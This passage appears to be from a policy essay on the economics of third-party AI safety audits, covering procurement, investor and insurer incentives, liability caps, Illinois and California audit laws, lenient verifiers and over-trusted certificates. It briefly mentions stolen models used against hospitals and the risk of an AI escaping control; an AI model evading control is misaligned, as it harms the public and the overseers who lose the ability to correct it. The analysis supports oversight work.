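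Governments are large customers too. Some California agencies already use Anthropic's Claude, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). In March 2026 Newsom ordered the state's agencies to recommend new certifications for companies that want to sell it AI. But Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) explains that vendors would attest to their own policies. Self-attestation costs vendors little and gives the state no outside opinion. California could go further by requiring an audit from a certified verifier for its larger contracts.

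Investors may have the most to gain. If a developer is worth $500 billion and a serious incident would take 2% off its value, shareholders would lose $10 billion. An audit that reduced the chance of such an incident by a tenth of a percentage point would save them $10 million on average, five times its cost. A shareholder with 1% of the company would gain only $100,000 and wouldn't pay for the whole audit, but the board can buy it on behalf of all shareholders.

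Investors want to protect the share price, however, and a published report could lower it, so they may prefer an audit that only the board sees. They may also accept a risky release if the expected profit is larger than their expected loss, even when other people would bear most of the harm.

### Harm to people outside the contract

The calculation changes when the victims are neither customers nor shareholders. Suppose thieves could steal a model and use it to attack hospitals, causing $10 billion in damage. An audit of the developer's security costs $2 million and reduces the yearly chance of such an attack by 0.1 percentage points, so it prevents an average of $10 million in damage a year.

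The hospitals might struggle to make the developer pay, because the thieves carried out the attack. If the hospitals have a 10% chance of succeeding, the audit saves the developer and its insurer together only $1 million a year. The insurer's share is $30,000, since it pays at most $300 million of the $10 billion. Buying the audit would leave the developer about $1 million worse off, although the public would gain five times what the audit cost. The developer might still buy it for fear of a falling share price, but only if people would be likely to trace the stolen model back to the company.

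Actual policy limits are low compared with such losses. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could pay damages above its limit from its own funds, but a smaller one would go bankrupt. No payment could make up for a harm such as thousands of deaths.

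American law partly deals with this problem in nuclear power. Operators must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors share the excess, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Every operator therefore has a reason to care whether the others are safe. AI developers could set up a similar scheme, and would then want each other to be audited. But the nuclear law caps the industry's liability, so the public bears the risk of any damage above the cap, as it would have under the original SB 813.

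Insurance also works badly for an event that has never happened, because the insurer has no past claims to base a price on. It may charge too much, refuse cover or guess. An audit report gives it some evidence of the developer's precautions, but nobody can yet say with confidence how much a particular safeguard reduces the chance of an AI escaping control.

Customer demand also does not cover unreleased models, because customers can insist on audits only of the products they buy. An unreleased model was behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, which had no contract through which to ask about it.

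### Companies with undemanding customers

Some developers sell mainly to the public. A person choosing a free chatbot is unlikely to ask for an audit report, and someone who downloads an open-weight model may never deal with its developer. If audits help win contracts only with banks, hospitals and governments, developers with few such customers have little reason to pay for audits, however dangerous their models are.

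In July 2026 Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a law requiring yearly independent audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the Assembly committee, auditors will get all the material they reasonably need to check whether a developer has complied with the law, and the developer must publish a summary of the auditor's findings. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. The law creates a market for audits, but it doesn't solve the problem of developers choosing and hiring their own auditors.

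California may follow. On November 18, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended that the state set basic standards for all AI companies and require independent checks throughout training, development and use. These proposals, made ten weeks after Newsom signed SB 813, suggest that his administration doubted voluntary demand would be enough.

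### Verifiers that compete on leniency

If customers and insurers reward a certificate, developers will want the verifier most likely to grant one. In the earlier example, the certificate brought in $2.5 million and the audit cost $2 million. On average, the developer would lose $500,000 with a strict verifier that passes 60% of its clients and gain $375,000 with a lenient one that charges the same and passes 95%. The Senate Judiciary Committee warned in 2025 that, for this reason, competition between certifiers could become a race to the bottom.

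The threat of losing certification could deter verifiers from being lenient. Suppose a verifier normally makes a profit of $3 million a year, and leniency would add $1 million a year. A five-year ban would cost it $15 million in normal profit, so leniency would be unprofitable if the chance of a ban were above about 7% a year. The state wouldn't have to catch many lenient verifiers, but it would have to re-check some audits, which SB 813 doesn't explicitly require. The state might also hesitate to ban a verifier. Fathom estimated in 2025 that only a handful of organisations had the expertise to qualify under the original bill, so losing one could leave developers with nobody suitable to hire.

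Insurers have a better reason to be strict, because they pay when a verifier misses something. An insurer could refuse discounts to companies certified by a verifier whose clients keep making claims. This should work for common failures, such as leaked customer data, but much less well for a disaster that happens once in fifty years, because a lenient verifier could collect fees for decades before any insurer noticed. A company that sells policies on behalf of insurers may also earn more by selling many policies than by turning risky clients away.

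Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework suggests using government money or a shared fund to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer. Either option would bring back the problem of who pays, which a voluntary market was supposed to avoid.

### Certificates that people mistake for safety

Even a certificate issued honestly leaves some risk. Suppose 10 out of 100 AI systems have a serious flaw, and an audit detects 6 of the 10 without rejecting any sound system. It passes the other 94, including 4 with a serious flaw. The chance that a certified system has a serious flaw is then about 4%, down from 10% before the audit, but a business that treats the certificate as a guarantee may use the system more widely or stop watching it. If certified systems did three times as much dangerous work as they would have done without the certificate, the 4 flawed ones would cause more harm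 in total than all 10 would have caused without the audit.

State certification could make the misunderstanding worse, because a customer may hear that California approved the verifier and assume the state also approved the model. The notice required by SB 813 is meant to prevent this, but it will appear on the agency's website, where few buyers are likely to see it. A certificate that named the model version, the date and the risks the verifier had not examined would make buyers more likely to understand what they were buying.
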